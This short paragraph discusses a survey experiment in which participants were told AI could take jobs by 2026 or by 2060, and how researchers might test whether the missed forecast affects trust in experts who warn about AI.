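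In March 2024, Menon and Zhang told some participants that AI could take jobs across many professions by 2026, and others that it would happen by 2060. With 2026 nearly over and nothing on that scale in sight, they could begin to test the effect of a missed date by asking both groups how much they now trust experts who warn about AI. They might well find no difference, since the statements in Battiston and colleagues' experiment had no measurable effect after two months. People who heard the same forecast every week from a politician or a union leader would be more likely to remember it.
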